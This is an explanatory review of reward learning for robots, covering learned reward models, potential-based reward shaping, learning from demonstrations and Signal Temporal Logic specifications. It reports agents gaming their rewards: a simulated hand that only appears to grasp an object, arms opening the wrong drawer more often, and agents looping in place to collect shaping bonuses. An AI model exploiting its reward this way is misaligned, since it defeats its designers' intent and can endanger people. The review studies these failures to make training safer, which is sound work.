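Exploits of this kind have happened in robotics before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 case in which people watched a simulated hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

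Luo and colleagues ran the most careful recent test. They told a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, and trained it with Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against an instruction. The test optimises a policy against a learned reward, but it is not inverse reinforcement learning on the drawer task, because Robometer learned from a large collection of robot recordings, including failures. The design isolates the reward's effect well because a control group had the same starting policy, training method and budget, but took its reward from the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened.

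The starting policy opened the correct drawer on 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the upper drawer further on 14.1%. Over five training runs with Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. In the control group, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues also ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition. There, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training and to 10.0% after the control training.

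Robometer could barely distinguish successes from wrong-drawer failures, even though its overall accuracy and the success rate both looked good. Given a success and a wrong-drawer failure, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time. With a random success and a random failure, it did so 85% of the time, because most failures were fumbles that accomplished nothing and were easy to mark down.

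Luo and colleagues explain the rise with a formula for training that rewards a policy but also penalises it for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum, the frequency of each kind of attempt is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 overall, which leaves about 0.18 for the fumbles. If every attempt got its group's average score and β were 1, successes would go from 17.2% to 23.2% and wrong drawers from 14.1% to 18.4%, while fumbles would become less common. Wrong drawers can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than what the robot mostly does already.

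Luo and colleagues tested this explanation on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. The rate of such stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

Opening the wrong drawer is a failure, but it is unsafe only if a requirement forbids it. The experiment still raises a serious safety concern, because many accidents involve doing the right sort of thing to the wrong object.

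In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a real robot arm using Robometer's scores and a human's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. On a cup-stacking task, the arm's success rate fell from 45% (9 of 20 trials) before training to 5% (1 of 20) after. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave a progress score of around 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. It isn't clear that the robot exploited this, but a policy has little incentive to act if it gets half the reward for doing nothing.

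Adding failures to the reward model's training data raised the average success rate across three tasks. After training, it was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with versions adapted on five or ten extra recordings per task. The failures could even come from a simulator or from a person using their bare hands. But with twenty recordings of the robot's own attempts per task, the reward model ranked attempts worse than with none, although Thiruvenkadam and colleagues can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

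Testing reward models for accuracy in advance seems to help engineers who want a safe one catch broken rewards, but not rank the good ones. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy it trained. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 on the real robot, which could easily be chance with 15 data points. The difference may reflect which models they compared. Lee and colleagues included versions of a model from before and throughout its training, so some were very poor, while most of the rewards in the robot study were already decent.

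Luo and colleagues propose a more specific check, in which one runs the untrained policy, labels its failures by kind, and sees whether any harmful kind scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, the check requires someone to name the harmful kind of failure first.

### When an inferred reward generalises

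None of this means that rewards learned from demonstrations usually fail. The reward model that Lee and colleagues built improved the training of real robots and came closer to human-provided rewards than a leading commercial model did. (In the drawer test it increased wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points, so a reward can be useful and exploitable at once.)

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger counter-case. The researchers learned a reward from five demonstrations of a robot arm opening a box. They tracked how points on the gripper and the box moved relative to each other, and a language model wrote a short program that turned those movements into a progress score. They then changed the set-up and trained a new policy on the unchanged reward for 30 minutes. The table gives successes in 20 trials, next to those for ReWiND, a neural network reward that is also learned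 from demonstrations.

| Change since the demonstrations | Program from five demonstrations | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Positions shifted by 5 cm | 20 | 10 |
| Positions shifted by 10 cm | 19 | 0 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45° | 15 | 2 |
| First new box | 18 | 0 |
| Second new box | 17 | 0 |

In simulation, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same five successes. The network tracked progress through successful attempts slightly better than the program, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.97. But when the test included failed and random attempts, the network's ranking of them had a correlation of 0.60 with the true ranking, against 0.80 for the program. Since both used the same demonstrations, the demonstrations alone can't explain the program's advantage. The restricted form of the reward, and whatever the language model had already learned about opening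 boxes, partly made up for the lack of negative examples.

These trials measured whether the box opened, not what else the arm hit on the way. The learned score was also only a bonus added to a separate success signal. Xu and colleagues used the potential-based form for this bonus so that even a badly wrong score would leave the optimal policies unchanged.

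## What reward shaping from demonstrations preserves, and what it does not

Xu and colleagues could tolerate a badly wrong progress score because they added it in a form that cannot change which policies are best. This guarantee comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). It makes shaping a fairly safe way to use demonstrations of unknown quality, but it preserves only the behavior that the base reward encourages. If a demonstrator kept away from people but the base reward doesn't account for them, the reward gives a fully trained robot no incentive to keep away from them.

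### A bonus that changes the task

A robot starts at one end of a corridor of four squares: start, s1, s2 and goal. Reaching the goal earns 5 and ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight there takes three moves and is worth 0.9² × 5, or 4.05. To help the robot find the goal, an engineer adds a bonus of 1 every time the robot enters s1 or s2. Going straight is now worth 1 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 5.95. But moving back and forth between s1 and s2 forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

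Shaping rewards have led agents to move in loops instead of reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. They gave the agent a bonus for every move right or down, and its performance worsened during training because it found a loop that earned more reward than reaching the goal.

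### Why a difference of potentials is harmless

The solution of Ng and colleagues is to give every state a number, its potential Φ, and to make the bonus for moving from state s to state s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping reward F adds the potential Φ of the state the robot enters, discounted by one step, and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. The theorem is that, for any bounded Φ, a policy is optimal for the base reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the base reward alone.

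To prove it, add up the bonuses. If the robot passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, its discounted bonuses total

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(x₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n moves, only −Φ(x₀) + γⁿΦ(xₙ) remains, and the second term shrinks to zero as n grows. The shaping rewards therefore add up to −Φ(x₀) on every run from x₀. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

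In the corridor, let s1 and s2 have a potential of 1 and the other squares 0. The bonus is now 0.9 for entering s1 from the start, −0.1 for each move between s1 and s2, and −1 for moving from s2 to the goal. Moving between s1 and s2 forever has a discounted return of 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. Going to the goal has a discounted return of 0.9 − 0.09 + 0.81 × (5 − 1) = 4.05, the same as without the bonus.

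Klassen points out that shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. A policy whose return is 1 below the best is still 1 below it after shaping. The base and shaped rewards therefore rank all policies identically, so neither is a hackable proxy for the other, even by the strict standard of Skalse, Howe and colleagues.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from scaling it by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy the best one in some environment. An engineer who knows the environment well may still be able to use a different bonus without changing which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the theorem by characterising all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

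The formula is easy to get slightly wrong. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains robot arms with a learned measure of task progress, warns against rewarding the plain increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the correct bonus plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), so the robot gets a little extra reward for every step it spends in a state with high potential. If s1 and s2 had potentials of 6, shuttling between them would be worth 6 under this reward, while going to the goal would be worth only 5.19. A robot arm trained this way may hold a part just above its slot instead of risking the insertion.

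Shaping can also go wrong in tasks that end, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(xₙ) does not vanish after finitely many moves. Every state that ends a run therefore needs a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Suppose falling into a stairwell next to the start ends the run with no base reward. If the engineer gives the stairwell a potential of 10 because it is close to the goal in a straight line, falling in is worth 9, more than twice as much as reaching the goal.

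### Turning demonstrations into a potential

In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) use demonstrations to define the potential function. They assume that engineers can usually write a sparse base reward, nonzero only when the robot reaches the goal or can no longer reach it.

Their method first rescales every state variable to run from 0 to 1. It then compares the robot's current state s and action a with each recorded state and action. If the actions differ, the similarity is zero. If they match, it is

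exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

where s_d is the recorded state and σ sets how far a recording's influence reaches. This is a bell curve, equal to 1 when the states are identical. The potential Φ(s, a) is the highest similarity to any recording. With σ at 0.2, a state that differs from a recorded one by half the range of one variable still gets 0.54 for the demonstrated action.

The potential can enter training as a shaping bonus, or it can set the learner's initial Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, given the same experience, both versions make the same updates throughout learning. So a potential built from demonstrations acts as a first guess about which actions are good, and training revises that guess.

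Brys and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole task, with demonstrations recorded from a near-optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With a single demonstration of 128 steps, the shaped learner improved much faster than one that used only the base reward. It reached near-optimal policies with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than those needed by a decision tree trained to copy the recorded actions. The decision tree did better with the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, because it smoothed out the random moves, while the potential encouraged the learner to repeat them.

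The second test used a public version of the game Super Mario Bros., with four demonstrators of very different skill:

| Demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Poorly trained agent | 962 |
| Hand-written rule that always moves right | 1,250 |
| Human player | 1,924 |
| Near-optimal agent | 2,619 |

Given one recorded game from any of them, the learner that used the potential matched or beat every alternative. (In Mario the potential only set the initial values, which worked better than also adding the bonus.)

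A poor demonstration gives high potentials to the wrong states and actions. The learner tries those first, collects little base reward and lowers its estimates of their value. This can waste a lot of training time, but the potentials can't outweigh the base reward, because the bonuses cancel over any complete run.

### When the potential depends on the action

The proof above assumed that Φ depends only on the state. In the method of Brys and colleagues, Φ also depends on the action, so the bonuses add up to −Φ(x₀, a₀), which depends on the robot's choice of first action a₀. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the theorem to this case, provided the robot picks the action with the highest sum of shaped value and potential, not the highest shaped value alone.

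In the corridor, going forward from s2 is worth 5, and going back to s1 and then returning is worth 4.05. Suppose the demonstrator went forward from s2, and only that choice gets a potential of 1. The shaped values are then 4 for going forward and 4.05 for going back. A robot that picks the action with the larger shaped value will turn round just before the goal, because of a bonus meant to encourage it to go forward. Adding the potential back restores the value of going forward to 5.

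Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, state that without the correction, the original and shaped tasks generally have different optimal policies. Their method trains generative models on the demonstrations to produce the potential, which lets it handle states and actions with around 30 dimensions. They also tried it on a real seven-jointed arm. Brys and colleagues cite the extended theorem without its condition, which leaves a gap in the argument for their cart-pole runs but not for their Mario runs.

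### An inferred reward as the potential

In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) replaced the similarity score with a reward recovered by IRL. They inferred a weighted sum of state features from the demonstrations and used it as a shaping potential on top of the base reward. Using an inferred reward this way is much safer than making it the robot's only objective, because its errors can slow training but not change the optimal policy.

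They tested it in a maze where the reward is −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for reaching the goal. A run ends after 6,000 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. The first author recorded ten demonstrations with no wall collisions. The table shows the average total reward in the first and last of 150 runs.

| Learner | First run | Last run |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | −223 |
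| Inferred reward as a fixed potential | −7,973 | −166 |
| Similarity potential from Brys and colleagues | −324 | −186 |
| Human demonstrator | −328 | −328 |

By the last run, all the learners were doing better than the demonstrator, and the differences among the learners were not statistically significant. The learner with the fixed potential overtook the demonstrator first, after 90 runs, compared with 110 for the learner without demonstrations.

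The first run is more worrying. An agent that wanders for all 6,000 steps without touching a wall scores −6,000, so an average of −7,973 means at least about 200 collisions, whereas the demonstrations contained none. Suay and colleagues don't explain the low score, but the recordings held only the agent's horizontal and vertical position, and a simple weighted sum of these would rise steadily towards one corner whether or not a wall was in the way. The theorem doesn't rule out such collisions, because it concerns the value of policies and not what the robot does while learning. Collisions do no damage in a simulated maze, but 200 of them could wreck a real robot or hurt someone.

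Demonstrations can also make early training safer. The similarity potential set the agent's initial values, and the agent's first run was about as good as the demonstrator's. The agent then lost the demonstrator's careful behaviour as it explored, and took about 136 runs to get back to the demonstrator's level. It learned to be careful again because the base reward penalised walls.

Suay and colleagues also tried a potential that changes during training, using a technique from Harutyunyan and colleagues that is meant to turn any reward into a potential. It did best in Mario, where it overtook the human demonstrator after about 4,000 games, compared with 11,000 for ordinary learning. But Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, later found a mistake in the proof behind the technique. Harutyunyan and colleagues corrected for the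 potential's initial value, which is zero, when they should have corrected for its current value.

They demonstrated the flaw on a grid of four squares, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. With the right correction it did, but then good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward alone. It tilts the robot's choice of actions towards the advice and gradually reduces the tilt to zero. (A changing potential that depends only on the state does not have this problem, since the amount to correct for is the same for every action.)

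### Following a demonstration to the wrong goal

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration and no record of the actions. At each step, the robot's input includes the state that the demonstrator reached at the next step, and the potential is minus the distance between that state and the robot's own. If the robot aimed for one square and reached another, it also stores the attempt as if the second square had been the target. Wang and colleagues prove that none of this changes the optimal policies. The base reward doesn't depend on the target, so the best actions are the same for every target, and the distance bonus cancels as usual.

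D-Shape was tested on empty grids up to 30 squares wide, with a reward of −1 for each step. Some demonstrations went to the wrong place, up to 12 steps from the true goal on the largest grid, but D-Shape still converged on the optimal score every time. A comparison agent, trained with a plain penalty for distance from the demonstration, also reached the optimal score when the penalty's weight was tuned. With a higher weight and a poor demonstration, its score moved away from the optimum as training went on.

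One of their results bears on safety, although they don't discuss it in those terms. On an empty grid, many routes to the opposite corner are equally short. The demonstrator followed the bottom and right edges, and the trained agent mostly did the same. An agent trained with shaping can therefore keep a demonstrator's habits when the alternatives earn the same base reward. If a habit earns even slightly less base reward than an alternative, the theorem gives no reason to expect the habit to last.

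### How safe habits disappear

The corridor could also contain a hazardous square, h, such as a spot where people stand. The path from the start to the goal through h takes two moves instead of three. Every demonstrator avoids h and goes through s1 and s2, but the base reward is still just 5 at the goal.

| Reward the robot trains on | Value by s1 and s2 | Value through the hazard | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
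| Base reward only | 4.05 | 4.50 | Hazard |
| Base, with a potential of 1 on s1 and s2 | 4.05 | 4.50 | Hazard |
| Base, with a potential of 100 on s1 and s2 | 4.05 | 4.50 | Hazard |
| Base, with a one-time bonus of 1 each for s1 and s2 | 5.95 | 4.50 | s1 and s2 |
| Base with a penalty of 1 for h, and a potential of 1 on s1 and s2 | 4.05 | 3.50 | s1 and s2 |

No potential, however large, can make the robot keep the demonstrators' detour, because the shaping bonuses cancel. This cancellation prevents bad demonstrations from doing harm, but it also means that good ones cannot serve as a safety measure. Likewise, if the base reward in the warehouse counts only deliveries, the shorter route through the aisle is best, however many recordings show the longer way around.

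A large potential may even hide the problem early in training. With a potential of 100, the first move into s1 gives an immediate reward of 90, while the first move into the hazard gives none. The robot will strongly favour the safe route until it learns that the last move from s2 has a net reward of −95. Engineers who check its behaviour before then could easily conclude that it has learned the demonstrators' caution.

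The one-time bonus keeps the robot out of the hazard because it changes the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, notes that such milestone bonuses avoid endless loops but can still change which runs the robot prefers. Here the change is good, but if the demonstrators had gone through the hazard, the same kind of bonus would have strengthened the robot's preference for going through it.

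Other methods that keep the robot close to the demonstrations have the same drawback. One common approach penalises every difference between the robot's action and the recorded one. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti object that the robot then keeps the demonstrator's mistakes and has to compromise when demonstrators disagree. If half of them steer left around a post and half steer right, averaging their actions steers the robot into the post.

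The dependable solution is to penalise the hazard in the base reward, as in the last row of the table. Any penalty above 0.45 is enough, and shaping will then preserve the safe route just as it preserved the dangerous one. But someone has to know about the hazard and set the penalty, and part of the reason for using demonstrations was to avoid having to write such things down.

### When there is no base reward

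All these guarantees require a trusted base reward. Apprenticeship learning has none, because the inferred reward is the only one. Suppose a faulty inference gives a reward of 5 for the goal and 1 for each entry into s1 or s2, because the demonstrators always passed through those states. If this is the robot's only reward, it will shuttle between s1 and s2 forever. If the values of 1 are instead used as potentials to shape a trusted reward of 5 for the goal, they don't change the optimal policy.

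Adding potential-based shaping to an inferred reward doesn't fix this either, because shaping preserves that reward's optimal policies, including any that drive across the door square. The same limit applies to the bonus that Puranic and colleagues add during training in their own method, since the reward underneath it also comes from demonstrations. The warning that a wrong inferred reward can produce an unsafe policy is mostly about cases like these, where the underlying reward is itself inferred.

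### Shaping in recent robot learning

Recent work mostly uses the theorem to make learned progress scores safe to train on. *Robo-Dopamine* gives a base reward of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and uses its learned progress score only as a potential. Xu and colleagues found that a progress score alone could make training unstable, because a near miss, such as dropping an object at the last moment, is so close to success. They therefore also count the milestones the robot has passed and give each one its own potential. The count is part of the robot's state, so the bonuses still cancel. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gets the potential from a vision-language model and keeps improving it during training.

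These designs protect the robot from a faulty score, which robots easily exploit. But a base reward for completion alone does not penalize the arm for hitting things on the way. If the people in the demonstrations moved slowly near a glass, the robot may at first learn from the potential to do the same, but further training will remove the habit if moving faster finishes the task sooner.

The proof also assumes an idealised learner. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods and asks when the guarantee holds in modern training software. One complication is the replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learner trains on repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the robot took those steps, their stored bonuses may no longer cancel against the new ones. Bahrpeyma also writes that established theory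 "guarantees safety for fixed shaping signals". Safety here means that the optimal policies for the base reward stay optimal, so a policy can be safe in this sense and still drive through the hazard on every run.

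## What a formal specification says and how it scores a trajectory

Every run of the robot either satisfies or violates a formal task specification such as "never enter the hazard", so the engineer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty.

Puranic and colleagues write their specifications in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. STL formulas describe signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. Each formula also gives a run a numerical score, called its robustness. Engineers can use this score to rank demonstrations or train a robot, but its weaknesses can reintroduce the problem of the wrong reward.

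### The grammar and the scoring rules

The smallest formula is a predicate, f(x(t)) > 0, where x(t) is the robot's recorded state and action at time t and f turns them into a number. For "at least 1 metre from the obstacle", f is the distance minus 1. (Whether a distance of exactly 1 counts makes no difference to the score.) With μ for a predicate, the grammar is

φ ::= μ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | G_I φ | F_I φ | φ U_I φ

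so a formula is either a predicate or one of five combinations of smaller formulas. I is a time interval, such as the next ten seconds. The table gives the standard min-max scoring rules, which Puranic adopts, with ρ for robustness.

| Formula | When it holds | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| μ | f(x(t)) > 0 | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ ("not") | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | Both hold | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
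| G_I φ ("always") | φ holds at every moment in I | The smallest ρ(φ) in I |
| F_I φ ("eventually") | φ holds at some moment in I | The largest ρ(φ) in I |
| φ U_I ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some moment in I, and φ at every moment before it | For each moment in I, the smaller of ρ(ψ) then and the lowest ρ(φ) before it; the largest of these |

"Or" is shorthand for a combination of "not" and "and", and its score is the larger of the scores of the two formulas it joins. Intervals count from the moment the formula is applied, so formulas can nest. For example, "always (eventually within an hour, at the charger)" means that the robot is never more than an hour from its next visit to the charger.

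Suppose a robot takes four readings on its way to a goal, and the specification is to always stay at least 1 unit from the obstacle and eventually get within 1 unit of the goal.

| Reading | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the obstacle | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Margin (distance − 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Distance from the goal | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Margin (1 − distance) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

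"Always" scores 0.2, the smallest obstacle margin, and "eventually" scores 0.5, the largest goal margin. Joining them with "and" gives 0.2, the lower of the two. If the deadline for reaching the goal were the third reading, "eventually" would score −1, and so would the whole specification.

A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it. A run that scores exactly 0 could do either. The size of the score also shows how much measurement error the result can tolerate. In this example, the run still satisfies the specification if every distance is wrong by less than 0.2.

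The exact score can't be computed until the run ends, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the final score. After the first two readings, the interval for the obstacle rule is −1 to 1. The score can't end above 1 because the smallest margin so far is 1, and it can't end below −1 because a distance can't fall below 0.

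STL grew out of linear temporal logic (LTL), which also has "always", "eventually" and "until". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that STL, unlike LTL, applies to continuous signals and allows explicit time limits. LTL works with statements that are either true or false, such as "at the dock", so someone has to define which positions count as the dock. An LTL formula also doesn't measure how far a run is from satisfying or violating it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) differs more, because its formulas can bound probabilities. "The chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 25%" is a PCTL requirement, and it applies to a policy in a given environment, whereas an STL formula applies to a single run.

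### Hard and soft specifications

Hard specifications usually have the form "always φ", such as "the joint speeds always stay within their limits". Puranic also counts some repeated tasks as hard, such as a patrol robot's regular returns to the same area. Soft specifications concern performance.

Nothing in an STL formula marks it as a hard or soft requirement. If engineers join a safety rule and a goal with "and", the score is the smaller of the two margins, whichever requirement it comes from. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 unit from an obstacle and get within 1 unit of a goal. One run passes 0.9 units from the obstacle and gets within 0.5 units of the goal. Its margins are −0.1 and 0.5, so it scores −0.1. Another run stays 2 units from the obstacle but stops 1.3 units from the goal. Its margins are 1 and −0.3, so it scores −0.3. The unsafe run therefore scores higher than the safe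 one. Methods that distinguish hard requirements from soft ones have to score the formulas separately and then combine the scores.

The minimum does have an advantage over a sum of rewards, because under a joint specification a run through the aisle cannot score above zero, whatever it delivers. In a sum, a valuable enough delivery can outweigh the penalty for driving through the aisle.

### Tasks that need memory

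*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola et al., 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has to pick up a box at A and then deliver it to B. In STL this is F(at A ∧ F(at B)). Suppose A and B are at opposite ends of an aisle and the robot starts in the middle. It should turn towards A the first time it is in the middle and towards B the second time. A policy that depends only on position cannot do this, because the position is the same both times. A reward that depends only on position also fails, because it is the same on arrival at B whether or not the robot has visited A.

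An inferred reward can also go wrong if it depends on position alone. A flawless demonstration of the task includes one turn towards A and one towards B from the same spot. An algorithm looking for such a reward has to treat these turns as inconsistent choices, and more demonstrations only add more such pairs.

The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. Olivieri and colleagues describe how to convert a temporal formula into a finite automaton, which is a diagram of stages. Here the stages are "nothing done", "A visited" and "A, then B, visited". Including the current stage in the robot's state makes the reward Markovian again, because the reward can then depend on the stage. A state that records whether the robot is carrying the box already contains this memory. Tasks with deadlines also require clocks.

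Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward (one based only on the current state and action) can capture. This is true whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length.

In one example, a robot passes two junctions on every trip and must turn left at exactly one of them. Left-then-right and right-then-left are both acceptable, so both must earn the highest possible value. But then left and right are each optimal at both junctions, which makes left-then-left optimal too. To rule that out, the robot would have to remember its first turn.

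Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, though this one is partly a technicality. From a fixed start, a policy that moves right along the starting row gets exactly the same reward as "always right", even if it would move up in squares it never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a similar counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. A safety engineer has little reason to worry about such cases, but the junction example is a real limit.

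Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. They tested one on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Their task definitions don't include formulas like "A, then B", and they leave rewards that depend on history to later work, so the theorem supports the case for temporal specifications only indirectly.

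### The score as a reward, without demonstrations

Since robustness is a number, a robot can train on it directly. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, did this with their own logic, which uses the same min-max rules but makes time limits optional. They argue that a robot putting a beer in the fridge shouldn't need a deadline for each step, and may fail if the designer sets one too tight. At the end of each attempt, the robot receives a single reward equal to the robustness of the whole attempt.

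Li and colleagues first trained a simulated arm with three joints. One task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and the other was to visit three goals in a set order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two ordinary rewards. One gave fixed amounts for goals and collisions, and the other was based on distances, with weights tuned by search. On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness was clearly better, and the fixed reward failed to produce a useful policy. They judged all the policies by robustness, which favours the learner that trained on it.

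Their test on a physical Baxter robot doesn't have this problem. The robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, and to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot. After 80 rounds of ten attempts of about six seconds each, the robot trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. The one trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open its gripper. During training, Li and colleagues removed the toaster and only reduced the reward when the arm passed through the space the toaster would occupy, so the specification did not have to prevent collisions while the robot was learning.

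Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, object that a single score at the end of a run gives every step the same credit. They instead score short stretches of the run and give each step its own reward. Despite the paper's title, this robustness reward replaces the usual reward instead of adding a potential-based shaping bonus to it, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues offers no protection if the formula is wrong.

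One of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's tests used the cart-pole task, where the usual reward is 1 for each step on which the pole stays within 12° of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre. A learner can earn this reward even if the cart drifts slowly sideways, as long as the episode ends before the cart reaches the edge. Their formula required the pole to stay within 2°, the cart to stay within 0.5 units, and the cart's speed to repeatedly drop below 0.01. For this test, they replaced the min-max rules with sums and products scaled between 0 and 1. The learner trained on robustness kept the pole up longer from early in training. They report balancing times and rewards, which do not show whether the drift stopped.

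In the other test, a simulated quadrotor had to get within 5 cm of a target within five seconds while turning at no more than 5° per second. The learner trained on the robustness reward improved faster and reached a higher normalised reward than the one trained on a hand-tuned reward. But the two learners were maximising different rewards, so comparing their normalised rewards can't show which one flew better.

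### What a good score can hide

A run that stays exactly 1.2 from the obstacle at all four readings scores 0.2 on the obstacle rule, the same as the run that came that close only once, but it is less safe. Suppose that at each reading there is an independent 5% chance that a wheel slips and brings the robot between 0.2 and 1 closer to the obstacle. A slip would violate the rule at only one reading in the run that came close once, so that run has a 5% chance of a violation, while the run that stayed close could violate it at any of the four readings and has an 18.5% chance.

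Scores on different scales cause another problem. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) describe a robot whose position must be above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and whose battery must be above 30%. At position 6, the joint score is 1 whether the battery is at 31% or 100%. Li and colleagues warn that a robot trained on such a score may work on only one part of the task. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh say that training can become erratic.

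The usual fix is to rescale the margins. Puranic does this with functions that keep every score within a fixed range. In the battery example, dividing each margin by the width of its scale gives 0.1 for position 6 and 0.01 for a battery at 31%, so the battery now determines the score. Rescaling doesn't change a margin's sign, so it can't turn a violation into a success, but it can change which of two runs scores higher. Someone still has to decide how much battery charge should count the same as one metre, which is much like choosing the size of a penalty.

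We also can't infer much about a policy from a high score on one run. Even ten successes out of ten, as with the toaster, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that training on average robustness may favour a policy that scores very well on some runs but often violates the specification on others. Suppose one policy scores 1 on 60% of its runs and −0.2 on the rest, while another scores 0.2 every time. The first has the higher average, 0.52, but violates the specification on 40% of its runs. Maximising the average would therefore select an unsafe policy even if the specification were correct.

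### Averaged and smoothed scores

Mehdipour and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with averages. They first scale every signal to run from −1 to 1. If φ holds at all N readings, with scores η₁ to η_N, then "always φ" scores

((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + η_N))^(1/N) − 1.

If φ fails at any reading, the score is the sum of the negative scores divided by N. Its sign always matches the min-max score's, so a positive score still guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. If distances in the example range from 0 to 10, the run that came close once now scores 0.103 and the run that stayed close scores 0.02.

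They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in turn. They planned one route to maximise the averaged score and another to maximise a smoothed version of the min-max score, then added random noise to the controls. Over 100 simulations at different noise levels, the first route failed 41% of the time and the second 58%. The first failed less often because it stayed in each region for several steps. The task had no obstacles, so the test gives little evidence about safety rules.

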